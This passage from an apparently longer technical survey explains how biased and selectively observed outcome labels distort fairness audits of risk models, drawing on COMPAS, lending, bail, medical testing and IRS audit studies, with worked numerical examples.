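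The legal article *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attributes the problem to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, rather than to the software. It also notes that earlier findings that COMPAS is well calibrated are about rearrest.

### What unrecorded offences do to the measured rates

A small example shows how much the measured rates can differ from the true ones. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In each group, 400 people reoffend, and a model flags 280 of them and 120 of the other 600. The model then has the same true positive rate (70%), false positive rate (20%) and precision (70%) in both groups.

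Now suppose the police record every offender in the first group but only 300 of the 400 in the second. An auditor who works from the records will count the other 100 as people who did not reoffend. What the auditor finds in the second group depends on whom the police missed:

| Second group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 70% | 20% | 70% | 40% |
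| Police miss 100 offenders at random | 70% | 27.1% | 52.5% | 40% |
| All 100 are people the model did not flag | 93.3% | 17.1% | 70% | 40% |
| All 100 are people the model flagged | 60% | 31.4% | 45% | 40% |

In the random case, the police miss 70 flagged offenders and 30 unflagged ones. The records show 300 offenders, of whom 210 were flagged, which is still 70%. But the auditor counts the 70 missing flagged offenders as false positives, which brings the total to 190 among 700 supposed non-offenders. The model therefore seems to flag innocent people in the second group too readily. If the court raises the cut-off for that group to correct this nonexistent difference, it will miss more of the group's real offenders.

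For random errors there is a general formula. If p is the true base rate and r is the share of offenders whom the police record, then

recorded false positive rate = [(1 − p) × FPR + (1 − r) × p × TPR] ÷ (1 − r × p)

where FPR and TPR are the true rates. The result is a weighted average of the two, so it is too high whenever the model flags offenders more often than non-offenders, as any useful model does. Precision shrinks in proportion to r, and so does the recorded rate of reoffending at each score. With r at 75%, people in a score band where 60% reoffend will appear to reoffend 45% of the time, and a score with perfect calibration for offending will look too harsh.

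Even equally accurate records can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose the police record 75% of offenders in both groups, but the first group has 400 offenders and the second has 200. The model still flags 70% of offenders and 20% of everyone else in each group. The recorded false positive rate will be 27.1% in the first group and 22.9% in the second. If the recording errors are random, equal accuracy is enough to compare true positive rates, but comparing false positive rates also requires equal base rates.

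### Bounds on the true error rates

An auditor rarely knows whom the police missed, but may be able to guess how many. Fogliato and colleagues worked out what follows from such a guess. Let TP be the share of a group that the model flagged and that has a recorded offence, FP the share it flagged without one, FN the share it did not flag but that has a record, and TN the rest. Let h be the share of the whole group who offended without a record. If there are no false arrests, then

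(FP − h) ÷ (FP + TN − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP ÷ (FP + TN − h)

FN ÷ (FN + TP + h) ≤ true miss rate ≤ (FN + h) ÷ (FN + TP + h)

TP ÷ (TP + FP) ≤ true precision ≤ (TP + h) ÷ (TP + FP)

The miss rate is the share of offenders the model did not flag, or one minus the true positive rate. The model flagged all the hidden offenders at one end of each range and none of them at the other. In the example with random errors, h is 10%. The true false positive rate could then be anywhere from 15% to 31.7%, the miss rate from 22.5% to 47.5%, and precision from 52.5% to 77.5%. The correct values of 20%, 30% and 70% lie inside these ranges, but so do values that would reverse the auditor's conclusion.

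Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS to test a common reading of the impossibility results, that the higher false positive rate for Black defendants is a side effect of their higher rate of reoffending and would disappear if both groups reoffended at the same rate. The recorded rates differ by 12 percentage points, so they asked what would follow if an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest. For simplicity, they assumed that the records for Black defendants were complete. They call this assumption implausible, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because h can stand for the additional hidden offending among white defendants.

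White defendants had a recorded false positive rate of 23% and a miss rate of 48%. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower miss rate. Both gaps would shrink only if the true false positive rate for white defendants were higher than recorded and their true miss rate were lower. The first condition requires that COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden offenders (white defendants whose reoffending was not recorded), and the second requires that it flagged more than 52% of them. Both cannot be true, so at least one gap must be wider than recorded. For most possible distributions of the hidden offenders, the disparities are larger than recorded.

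With a recorded reoffending rate of 39% for white defendants, the formulas give them a false positive rate, measured against actual reoffending, of between about 4% and 29%. Even the top of that range is far below the rate for Black defendants, which ProPublica found to be nearly twice the recorded false positive rate for white defendants. Equal offending would therefore not have produced equal error rates at this cut-off. Unequal base rates do not fully explain the gap, although the analysis does not show that offending was equal.

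Northpointe's defence of COMPAS is also sensitive to hidden offending. The tool passes a standard calibration test for rearrest, but it might fail the same test for reoffending if 4% of white defendants were hidden offenders. At 7%, it might fail however the hidden offenders were distributed. A second test compares the groups at each of the ten score levels. The tool would fail this test with 20 hidden offenders in the extreme case where they all had a score of 8, and with 30 if they were spread more evenly.

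The second dataset covers people whom Pennsylvania courts sentenced between 2004 and 2006. The state's sentencing commission had noticed that its tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have that tool, so they built a similar one, tested it on 55,031 offenders and found the same pattern. A hidden share of 3% among white offenders could explain the whole pattern. In the test by score level, 1,001 hidden reoffenders would be enough, in addition to the 13,552 on record, so the police would have missed 6.9% of white reoffenders. If the commission lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent error, it would widen the racial gap in scores, even though slightly uneven policing could have produced the discrepancy.

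The ranges are wide because they rest on so few assumptions. One measure of accuracy is the probability that a tool gives a random reoffender a higher score than a random non-reoffender. For white defendants, COMPAS has a recorded value of 0.69. With a hidden share of 12%, the true value could lie between 0.51, barely better than chance, and 0.84. Assumptions about who the hidden offenders are would narrow the range, but the data cannot confirm those assumptions.

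### Which criteria withstand which errors

The errors so far affected an audit of a finished model. They can also affect a model that developers train to be fair. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, asked whether a decision rule that satisfies a criterion on faulty data still satisfies it on correct data. In their setting, a firm accepts or rejects applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and a positive label means that someone is qualified:

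| Error in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | holds | holds | fails |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | holds | generally fails | holds |
| Features of the disadvantaged group understated | generally fails | generally fails | generally fails |

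The first two rows follow the same logic as the police example. If a biased recruiter overlooks qualified women at random, the women with a positive label are still a fair sample of qualified women, so the true positive rate remains accurate. The women with a negative label are a mixture of qualified and unqualified women, which distorts the false positive rate. Errors in favour of men have the opposite effect. Demographic parity is unaffected in both cases because it does not use the label, but it does not correct for errors in the applicants' test scores or other features.

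A firm can satisfy a fairness criterion and still leave people worse off. If it underestimates the disadvantaged group and must satisfy demographic parity or equal true positive rates, it raises the cut-off for both groups and accepts fewer people from each. The result can be much worse without a fairness constraint, though. In an experiment with US credit scores, even fairly small errors led an unconstrained lender to reject every Black applicant.

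The table also depends on the errors being random among the people they affect. If the recruiter overlooks mainly women with unusual careers, and the model gives those same women low scores, the measured true positive rate will be too high, like the 93.3% in the police example.

Requiring equal true positive rates can also fail when the label errors run in both directions. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) constructs a case in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. The best single rule for the recorded labels is right about everyone in the first group and finds two thirds of the true positives in the second. Measured against the recorded labels, its true positive rates are 100% and 50%. If a developer requires equal rates, the resulting rule has a recorded rate of 50% in both groups. The first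 group's real rate falls from 100% to 50%, while the second group's stays at two thirds. An audit using the same labels would still find the rates equal.

Such errors seem to matter more than the shortage of data about minorities, which usually gets more attention. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, or changed some or all of that group's positive labels to negative, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than the literature suggests, while wrong labels could do far more, especially when other features revealed who belonged to which group. The researchers treated the original labels as correct, however, and one of the seven datasets is COMPAS, where the label is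 rearrest.

Ceccon and colleagues propose, as a proof of concept, measures that an auditor could use to detect faulty labels from the data alone. An earlier experiment by Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, gives reason for caution. They used data on about 130,000 Americans, each with a score for how likely they were to sign up for a public service, and treated the scores as the truth, although a model had produced them. To create biased labels, they counted white people as positive from a score of 0.3 and Black people only from 0.7, instead of using 0.5 for everyone.

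When the researchers first made the share of people whose true label was positive equal in both groups, all six fairness metrics they tried correctly showed the least bias in the unaltered data. In the original data, where 54% of white people and 12% of Black people were positive, all six metrics showed substantial bias before the researchers had introduced any, and most barely changed when the labels became biased. An auditor with only this dataset could not have told whether the groups really differed or the labels were wrong.

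The missing information has to come from outside the dataset, either from a second measurement, like the blood tests in the health-care study, or from an assumption. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a way to make such assumptions explicit. The developer treats the recorded label as an unreliable record of an unobserved fair label and writes a rule that gives the probability of an error for each group. The developer then trains the model with this rule, and anyone who doubts the probability can change it and retrain the model.

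## What can be measured when outcomes are known only for those selected?

The imaginary bank with 200 applicants had a correct label for everyone. A real bank in its position would have repayment records for the 80 people it approved and none for the 120 it refused. It could list whose outcomes are missing, whereas police records don't distinguish an offender who was never caught from someone who never offended. But the bank can't treat the 80 as a fair sample of the 200, because it picked them for looking likely to repay.

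Selective labels are outcomes that become known only if a particular decision is made. US judges, for example, decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with the help of software that predicts whether the defendant will miss the court date or commit a new crime. A defendant in jail has little chance to do either, so the court learns whether a defendant would do so only for the people it releases. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Selective labels also occur in medicine, where doctors confirm cancer with a biopsy, which they perform mainly on patients who already seem likely to have it.

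An untested patient either has cancer or doesn't, and a later biopsy could show which. For an applicant who was refused a loan, the missing label is whether they would have repaid it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) counts both cases as selective labels, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

### From verification bias to selective labels

Medical researchers worked on this problem decades before computer scientists did. They judge a new test against a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease, but often only some patients receive it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only above a certain PSA level, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about cancer in men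 with lower levels.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes other reasons why some patients never get the test that would confirm their diagnosis. When a scan for spreading cancer shows nothing, a surgeon has no spot to take a sample from. Angiography, the best method of finding a blood clot in the lungs, is risky enough that doctors consider it unethical for low-risk patients. In one prostate study, 54 of the 145 men who qualified for a biopsy never had one, for unknown reasons.

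Suppose 1,000 people take a new test and 100 of them are ill. The test is positive for 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. Doctors then apply the reference standard to all 170 people who tested positive, but to only a random one in ten of those who tested negative. This second group has 83 people, of whom 2 are ill.

| | Everyone | Verified patients only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 80% (80 of 100) | 98% (80 of 82) |
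| False positive rate | 10% (90 of 900) | 53% (90 of 171) |
| Precision | 47% (80 of 170) | 47% (80 of 170) |

The test seems to detect almost everyone who has the disease and to give a false positive for half of those who don't. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how both the true positive rate and the false positive rate come out too high when doctors verify only positive results. Precision is correct here because the doctors' choice of whom to verify depended only on the test result. If they had also considered symptoms, precision could be wrong too.

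In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a method for correcting such figures that depends on the same condition. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot check this condition with the available data, because it concerns information that nobody recorded. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised, and another review in which 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease had the bias.

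Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, brought the idea into machine learning and gave it its current name. They studied whether software could make better bail decisions than judges. A judge may react to something in the courtroom that is never recorded in the database. If it also affects whether the defendant returns to court, released and jailed defendants with identical files will differ in risk. Their method avoids this problem by using the differences between individual decision-makers.

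### What the bank's records settle

The bank approved 50 applicants in Group A, of whom 40 repaid and 10 defaulted, and refused the other 50. Let u be the number of refused applicants who would have repaid. The group then contains 40 + u repayers and 10 + (50 − u) defaulters, so

true positive rate = 40 ÷ (40 + u)

false positive rate = 10 ÷ (60 − u)

The records say nothing about u, which could be anything from 0 to 50. In Group B, where the bank approved 24 repayers and 6 defaulters and refused 70 people, the rates are 24 ÷ (24 + u) and 6 ÷ (76 − u), with u between 0 and 70. The extremes are:

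| | No refused applicant would have repaid | Every refused applicant would have repaid | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, true positive rate | 100% | 44% | 80% |
| Group A, false positive rate | 17% | 100% | 20% |
| Group A, base rate | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Group B, true positive rate | 100% | 26% | 80% |
| Group B, false positive rate | 8% | 100% | 8.6% |
| Group B, base rate | 24% | 94% | 30% |

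The true positive rate could be 74 percentage points higher in Group A or 56 points higher in Group B. The range of possible rates is wider for Group B because the bank refused more of its members, so an auditor knows less about the group that is more likely to have a complaint.

Both extremes are far-fetched, since they require the bank to be either perfect at spotting defaulters or very bad at it, but ruling them out doesn't narrow the ranges much. If we assume only that refused applicants would have repaid no more often than approved ones, the lowest possible true positive rates rise to 50% and 30%. Narrower ranges require stronger assumptions about how often refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank never observed.

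The bank's records are enough to prove that it violates equalized odds, whatever the refused applicants would have done. Equal true positive rates would require u in Group B to be 0.6 times u in Group A, and equal false positive rates would require it to be 40 more than that. Either condition could hold alone, but they cannot both hold. Chouldechova's formula implies that equal error rates and equal precision would require equal base rates, and therefore equal selection rates, but the bank approved 50% of one group and 30% of the other. Without the missing outcomes, an auditor could not tell which error rate differs or whom the difference hurts.

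When fairness is measured only on approved applicants, the true and false positive rates are both 100% in each group, because everyone in the data received a loan. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the equal opportunity gap measured this way is always zero. For two other criteria, one of which compares accuracy, they show that a zero gap among accepted people does not guarantee a zero gap in the population. A system trained to shrink the measured gap can do so by changing whom it accepts, without treating the groups any more equally.

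Accuracy has the same problem, since the bank's decisions could be right for anywhere between 40% and 90% of all Group A applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based on released defendants may be too high where it matters most, if the people judges kept in jail would not have reoffended.

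### Predictive parity as a partial remedy

Precision depends only on the approved applicants, so the bank knows it is 80% in both groups. This is why Makhlouf and colleagues recommend predictive parity for lending. They argue that equalized odds and equal opportunity depend on false negatives and true negatives, which a lender does not normally observe.

The arithmetic is right, but the main objection, which their survey also makes, is that recall matters more than precision in lending, because giving loans to as many deserving applicants as possible does more for fairness than making sure that every borrower deserves one. The survey also warns that predictive parity ignores false negatives and is not sufficient where fairness depends on them. A bank can measure predictive parity, but that does not tell it whether recall is equal across groups. If the bank had approved only 5 people in Group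 B and 4 of them had repaid, precision would still be 80% in both groups, although 26 of the 30 people in Group B who would have repaid had been turned away.

The advice also depends on which prediction counts as positive. In a bail system, the positive prediction is "high risk". If judges follow the software and jail the people it flags, the court sees outcomes only for defendants with a negative prediction, so it can't compute precision. It can compare the share of defendants rated low risk in each group who missed court or reoffended. The more general advice would be to compare groups using only the people who received the decision that reveals the outcome.

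Precision can also be measured only for people who were selected. Suppose the bank wants to replace its loan officers with a model that would also approve 50 people in Group A. Of these, 30 already had loans, and 27 of them repaid. The officers refused the other 20, so the model's precision could be anywhere from 54% (27 of 50) to 94% (47 of 50). If the model approved only people who already had loans, its precision would be known exactly. The bank can therefore measure the precision of a stricter version of its old policy, but not of one that approves people the officers refused. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on bail research, describes the same core difficulty, which is that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is meant to improve.

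### Equal precision and unequal thresholds

Economists compared success rates long before the term "predictive parity" existed. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test: if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, lenders are probably holding minority borrowers to a higher standard. But precision averages over everyone above the lender's threshold, including people far above it, while a double standard affects the people close to it. This is known as the problem of infra-marginality.

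The bank's figures are compatible with a double standard. Suppose its loan officers can judge each applicant's chance of repaying exactly, and the applicants are as follows:

| Group | Applicants | Chance of repaying | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 95% | approved |
| A | 30 | 70% | approved |
| A | 50 | 20% | refused |
| B | 30 | 80% | approved |
| B | 8 | 75% | refused |
| B | 62 | almost none | refused |

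Precision is still 80% in both groups, but the bank lends to people in Group A with a 70% chance of repaying and refuses people in Group B with a 75% chance. The true positive rates are also equal, so an auditor could not detect this even with complete labels and would need to know each person's chance of repaying.

The outcome test can also indicate discrimination when officers hold every driver to the same standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine police officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying something illegal. White drivers have a chance of either 1% or 75%, and Black drivers of either 1% or 50%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. Under the outcome test, this difference would suggest that officers search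 Black drivers on weaker grounds, although they apply the same 10% threshold to both groups.

A second example from the same paper shows that adding selection rates does not always help. Police search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find something in 39% and 44% of the searches. The higher search rate and the lower success rate both suggest discrimination against red drivers. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers can produce these numbers, and red drivers are then held to the lower threshold, as suspected. But thresholds of 30% and 25% can produce the same numbers if guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group, and blue drivers then face the lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues developed a statistical model that estimates thresholds and risks together, applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found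 that the outcome test can mislead in real data as well.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, worked out when approval rates and repayment rates together can be trusted to show discrimination. Their test indicates discrimination against a group if it has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. They assume that, as the chance of repaying rises, the share of applicants who belong to that group either only rises or only falls. One group then has a lower chance of repaying overall, and also a lower average chance among people above any given threshold.

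The proof has two cases, and the auditor doesn't need to know which one applies. If the group is less creditworthy, its borrowers would repay no more often than the others under an equal or lower threshold, so a higher repayment rate means that the lender set a higher threshold for the group. If the group is more creditworthy, it would be approved at least as often under an equal or lower threshold, so a lower approval rate also means that its threshold was higher.

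The test can still miss discrimination, as in the bank example, where Group B has the lower approval rate but the same repayment rate. It can also indicate discrimination where there is none if the assumption fails. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender with a single threshold of 50% approves 50% of one group, which has a repayment rate of 62%, and 38% of the other, which has a repayment rate of 67%.

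They checked the assumption on data about online loans, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that it held approximately. However, the loan data included repayment only for people who had received loans, so this check also lacks outcomes for people who were not selected. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

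### When past bias favours the disadvantaged group

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that with selective labels, a model trained on a prejudiced lender's records can favor the group the lender was prejudiced against.

Suppose loan applicants in Groups A and B have identical files. In each group, a third have a 40% chance of repaying, a third 60% and a third 80%, and the loan officer can tell them apart in an interview that is not recorded in the data. The officer approves people in Group A if their chance of repaying is at least 50% but, out of prejudice, requires at least 70% for Group B. Approved applicants repay 70% of the time on average in Group A and 80% in Group B. A model trained on these loans will predict 70% and 80% for two groups whose true average is 60%. If the bank then lends to everyone with a prediction of at least 75%, it will approve everyone in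 Group B with this file and nobody in Group A.

In general, if μ is the average chance of repaying for people with a given file, d is the amount by which the interview raises or lowers one person's chance, and t is the officer's threshold, then

predicted chance = μ + average of d among people with d ≥ t − μ

If a decision-maker holds a group to a higher threshold out of prejudice, only members with better prospects are selected, so the group looks better in the outcome data the more prejudiced the decision-maker is. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In police searches, prejudice lowers the threshold for searching someone. Officers search more Black pedestrians who carry no contraband, so a model trained on the search results predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians.

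The model's favourable predictions overestimate repayment in both groups, and by more in Group B. A calibration check on approved applicants would not reveal this error, because approved Group B applicants with this file do repay 80% of the time.

Rambachan and Roth's result requires three conditions: outcomes are visible only after selection, the decision-maker holds one group to a different threshold, and the decision-maker uses relevant information that is missing from the data. It also requires that the recorded outcomes are correct and that the model may use group membership. If the model can't use group membership, the effect can go in either direction, unless the other inputs reveal the group. Other kinds of prejudice, such as stereotypes that distort the decision-maker's estimates, may also lead to different results.

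The model also reproduces the bias if the developer trains it to predict the officer's decision or fills in "did not repay" for everyone the bank refused. Both labels are attractive because they are easy to create and cover all 200 applicants, but they introduce errors where the true outcomes are missing.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the effect with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons as the missing information and deleted some searches to imitate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, fewer Black pedestrians appeared in the riskier half of the predictions, but more did when the label was changed to the search decision. The simulation shows that the effect can be large enough to matter in realistic data, but the researchers built in the type of prejudice they assumed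 in their theory.

### Heart attacks in untested patients

In bias reversal, selection changes how a model compares two groups. Selection can also reverse a model's whole ranking, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of acute coronary syndrome. This condition is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, as in a heart attack. Doctors confirm it by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for selected patients. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is much easier to obtain but does not show every form of the condition.

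The researchers trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation at an urban academic hospital. The models predicted who would need a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers then applied them to 65,854 visits without catheterisation or a stress test, and checked who died or had another serious heart problem within 30 days. They also trained models on data from Chongqing in China, where every patient had undergone catheterisation, with a separate model for each form of the condition. The table shows how often a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above one without it (0.5 is chance):

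| Model | Stent or bypass, catheterised patients | Serious event, untested patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three models from the US hospital | 0.740 to 0.770 | 0.381 to 0.478 |
| Chongqing, blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Chongqing, unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Chongqing, all forms together | 0.687 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients, the three hospital models tended to give lower scores to those who later had serious events. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose patients for testing. Someone with a normal ECG undergoes catheterisation only if something else, such as severe symptoms or a blood test, worries the doctor. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG can therefore accompany disease that the ECG does not show, and the model learns to treat it as a warning sign, even though it is mostly reassuring in untested patients. Unstable angina often does not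 show on an ECG, and of the untested patients with the lowest scores for it, 34.3% had a serious event, compared with 5.7% of those with the highest.

The untested patients differ from the catheterised ones in this comparison, and so does the outcome being predicted. The unstable angina model also ranked catheterised patients the wrong way round for serious events (0.402), so selection may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers acknowledge that a serious event is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis.

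In their simulation, which isolates the effect of selection, the ranking reversed even though the model estimated the risk of tested patients perfectly. The researchers then tried to correct the reversal by giving more weight to tested patients who resembled the untested ones. Weights based only on the model's input left the score at 0.378. Weights that also used the doctor's additional information raised it to 0.638, but real data usually lack that information.

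## How can missing outcomes be estimated or bounded?

The imaginary bank approved 50 applicants in Group A, of whom 40 repaid, and refused the other 50. Its true positive rate for the group depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, and its records are compatible with any number from 0 to 50. The most direct way to find out is to lend to some of them anyway.

### Lending by lottery

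Suppose the bank picks 10 of the 50 by lottery and gives them loans, and 2 repay. That is 20% of the sample, so about 10 of the 50 would have repaid, and the true positive rate is about 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%. What the loan officers noticed in an interview doesn't bias the estimate, because the lottery doesn't depend on it. The choice has to be random, because if the officers picked the 10 most promising people instead, more of them would repay, and the estimated true positive rate would be too low.

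Ten loans are too few for a reliable estimate. Each repayer in the sample represents five people, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 26 repayers among the 50 people refused in Group A, so the true positive rate could be between 61% and 95%. In Group B, where the bank refused 70 people, ten random loans would give an estimate of 100% if nobody repaid, 77% if one person did and 63% if two did, so the correct figure of 80% isn't a possible result. A bank with a hundred times as many applicants could lend to 1,000 of the 5,000 people it refused in Group A and narrow the interval to between 78% and 82%, but about 800 of those loans would fail.

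The bank can reduce its losses by giving applicants unequal chances of approval. It can still estimate how many would repay, provided it knows each person's chance and nobody's is zero. If it approves half of the near misses and a tenth of the other applicants it would normally reject, each near miss who repays counts as two people and each of the others who repays counts as ten. Larger weights make the estimate depend more on a few individuals.

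Whether a lottery is acceptable depends on whom its mistakes harm. If a lottery approves a bad loan, the bank loses money and the borrower ends up in debt. A court that released defendants by lottery would put other people at risk. When the outcome can be learned only through something unpleasant, such as a search or an audit, a lottery imposes it on people who have done nothing wrong. But without some random selection, nobody may ever find out that a group is being turned away unfairly.

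### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of roughly one in 10,000 tax returns each year to learn how much tax people fail to pay. Its other audits target particular returns, so they provide little information about people who aren't audited. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of audit, using about 148 million returns for 2014, 780,627 targeted audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

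The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first method counts someone with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line relating the audit rate to this probability. Under conditions that the researchers checked against about 2.5 million voter records from North Carolina, the first method gives too small a gap and the second too large a one, so the true gap is between the two. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. An older method with weaker assumptions gave a range too wide to show which group the IRS audited more.

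Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. Perhaps Black claimants simply underpaid more. To check, the researchers had to compare people who underpaid by the same amount, which is the comparison that equalized odds requires. For each group and each level of underpayment, they used Bayes' rule:

audit rate at that level = (share of audited people at that level) × (group's audit rate) ÷ (share of the whole group at that level)

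If the IRS audited 2% of a group, 30% of those audited had underpaid by a certain amount, and 10% of the whole group had underpaid by that amount, then the audit rate among those underpayers was 0.3 × 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 6%. Targeted audits are enough to estimate the 30%, but estimating the 10% requires random audits. Black claimants had a higher audit rate than non-Black claimants at every level of underpayment.

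The random audits also made it possible to test other ways of choosing whom to audit. Elzayn and colleagues treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population whose true underpayments they knew, and simulated several rules that each selected 1.45% of claimants, the actual rate. The figures below use the first, more cautious method of estimating race:

| How the IRS chooses whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
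| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest true underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax. The claimants who underpay most are disproportionately non-Black and are usually hiding business income. Black claimants more often claim a child who doesn't meet the legal requirements, which leads to a large overclaim of credits. The main IRS program for auditing these claimants was designed to find overclaims, so the choice of target probably explains much of the gap, as the choice of cost did in the health-care study. It doesn't explain all of it, because the actual gap is larger than the one that would result from choosing audits with perfect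 knowledge of overclaims.

Changing the target would also change the kind of audits the IRS does. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, although it also recovers far more. In the random audits, examiners check a return almost line by line but can still miss hidden income, mainly among the rich, according to the researchers.

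### Judges who release more or fewer people

A court can't release defendants by lottery, but chance may already affect who is released. In New York City, defendants arrested at the same time and place come before different bail judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull use these differences between judges to estimate error rates without knowing what each jailed defendant would have done if released.

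Their method begins with some algebra. Let s be a group's selection rate, p its base rate, and c the covariance between selection and outcome, which measures how much more often the two coincide than they would by chance:

c = (share of the group that is both selected and positive) − s × p

People who are both selected and positive therefore make up s × p + c of the group. Dividing this by the share who are positive, p, gives

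true positive rate = s + c ÷ p

The remaining selected people make up s × (1 − p) − c of the group. Dividing this by the share who are negative, 1 − p, gives

false positive rate = s − c ÷ (1 − p)

In Group A, the bank approves 50% of applicants, the base rate is 50%, and 40% of applicants are approved and repay, so c = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The true positive rate is 0.5 + 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the false positive rate is 0.5 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. In Group B, the approval rate and base rate are both 30%, and 24% of applicants are approved and repay, so c = 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.15. The true positive rate is 0.3 + 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.8, and the false positive rate is 0.3 − 0.15 ÷ 0.7 = 0.086. These rates match the confusion matrix.

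The selection rates are known, but a base rate and a covariance are missing for each of the two groups. These four numbers are averages, so they can be estimated without filling in anyone's individual outcome. A bank that audits its own past decisions needs only the two base rates, because it already knows how many approved applicants repaid. Someone auditing a new algorithm also needs the covariances, because the algorithm might recommend release for people whom the judges jailed.

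If a judge released everyone, the share of that judge's defendants who miss court or are rearrested would be the base rate for all defendants, because cases reach judges by chance. No judge does this, so the economists extrapolate from judges who release fewer people. Suppose that among people released by judges with release rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the shares who miss court or are rearrested are 24%, 26%, 28% and 30%. The share rises by 2 points at each step, so extending the straight line gives 32% for a judge who releases everyone. The economists do this separately for each group, and estimate the covariances in the same way.

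The method assumes that the line keeps the same shape beyond the most lenient judge. In this example, the 32% estimate is correct only if half of the defendants jailed by that judge would have missed court or been rearrested if released. If 80% of them would have, the base rate is 35%. Data on the most lenient judge alone limit the base rate to between 27% and 37%, so the assumption matters less when some judges release nearly everyone. In New York, some released 85% or more. The method also requires that judges affect defendants' behaviour only by releasing or jailing them. That would be false if, for example, lenient judges also imposed stricter conditions on the people they released. The method does not require that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a strict judge releases.

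Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) applied the approach to judges themselves in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. They found that two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York came from judges releasing white defendants at higher rates than Black defendants with the same potential to miss a court date or be arrested again.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained a model on released defendants without using race as an input. The model recommended release for the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, the same share that judges released. The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. The model recommended release about 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted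 for 76% of the overall 10.4-point gap in its recommendations (77% in the 2020 working paper).

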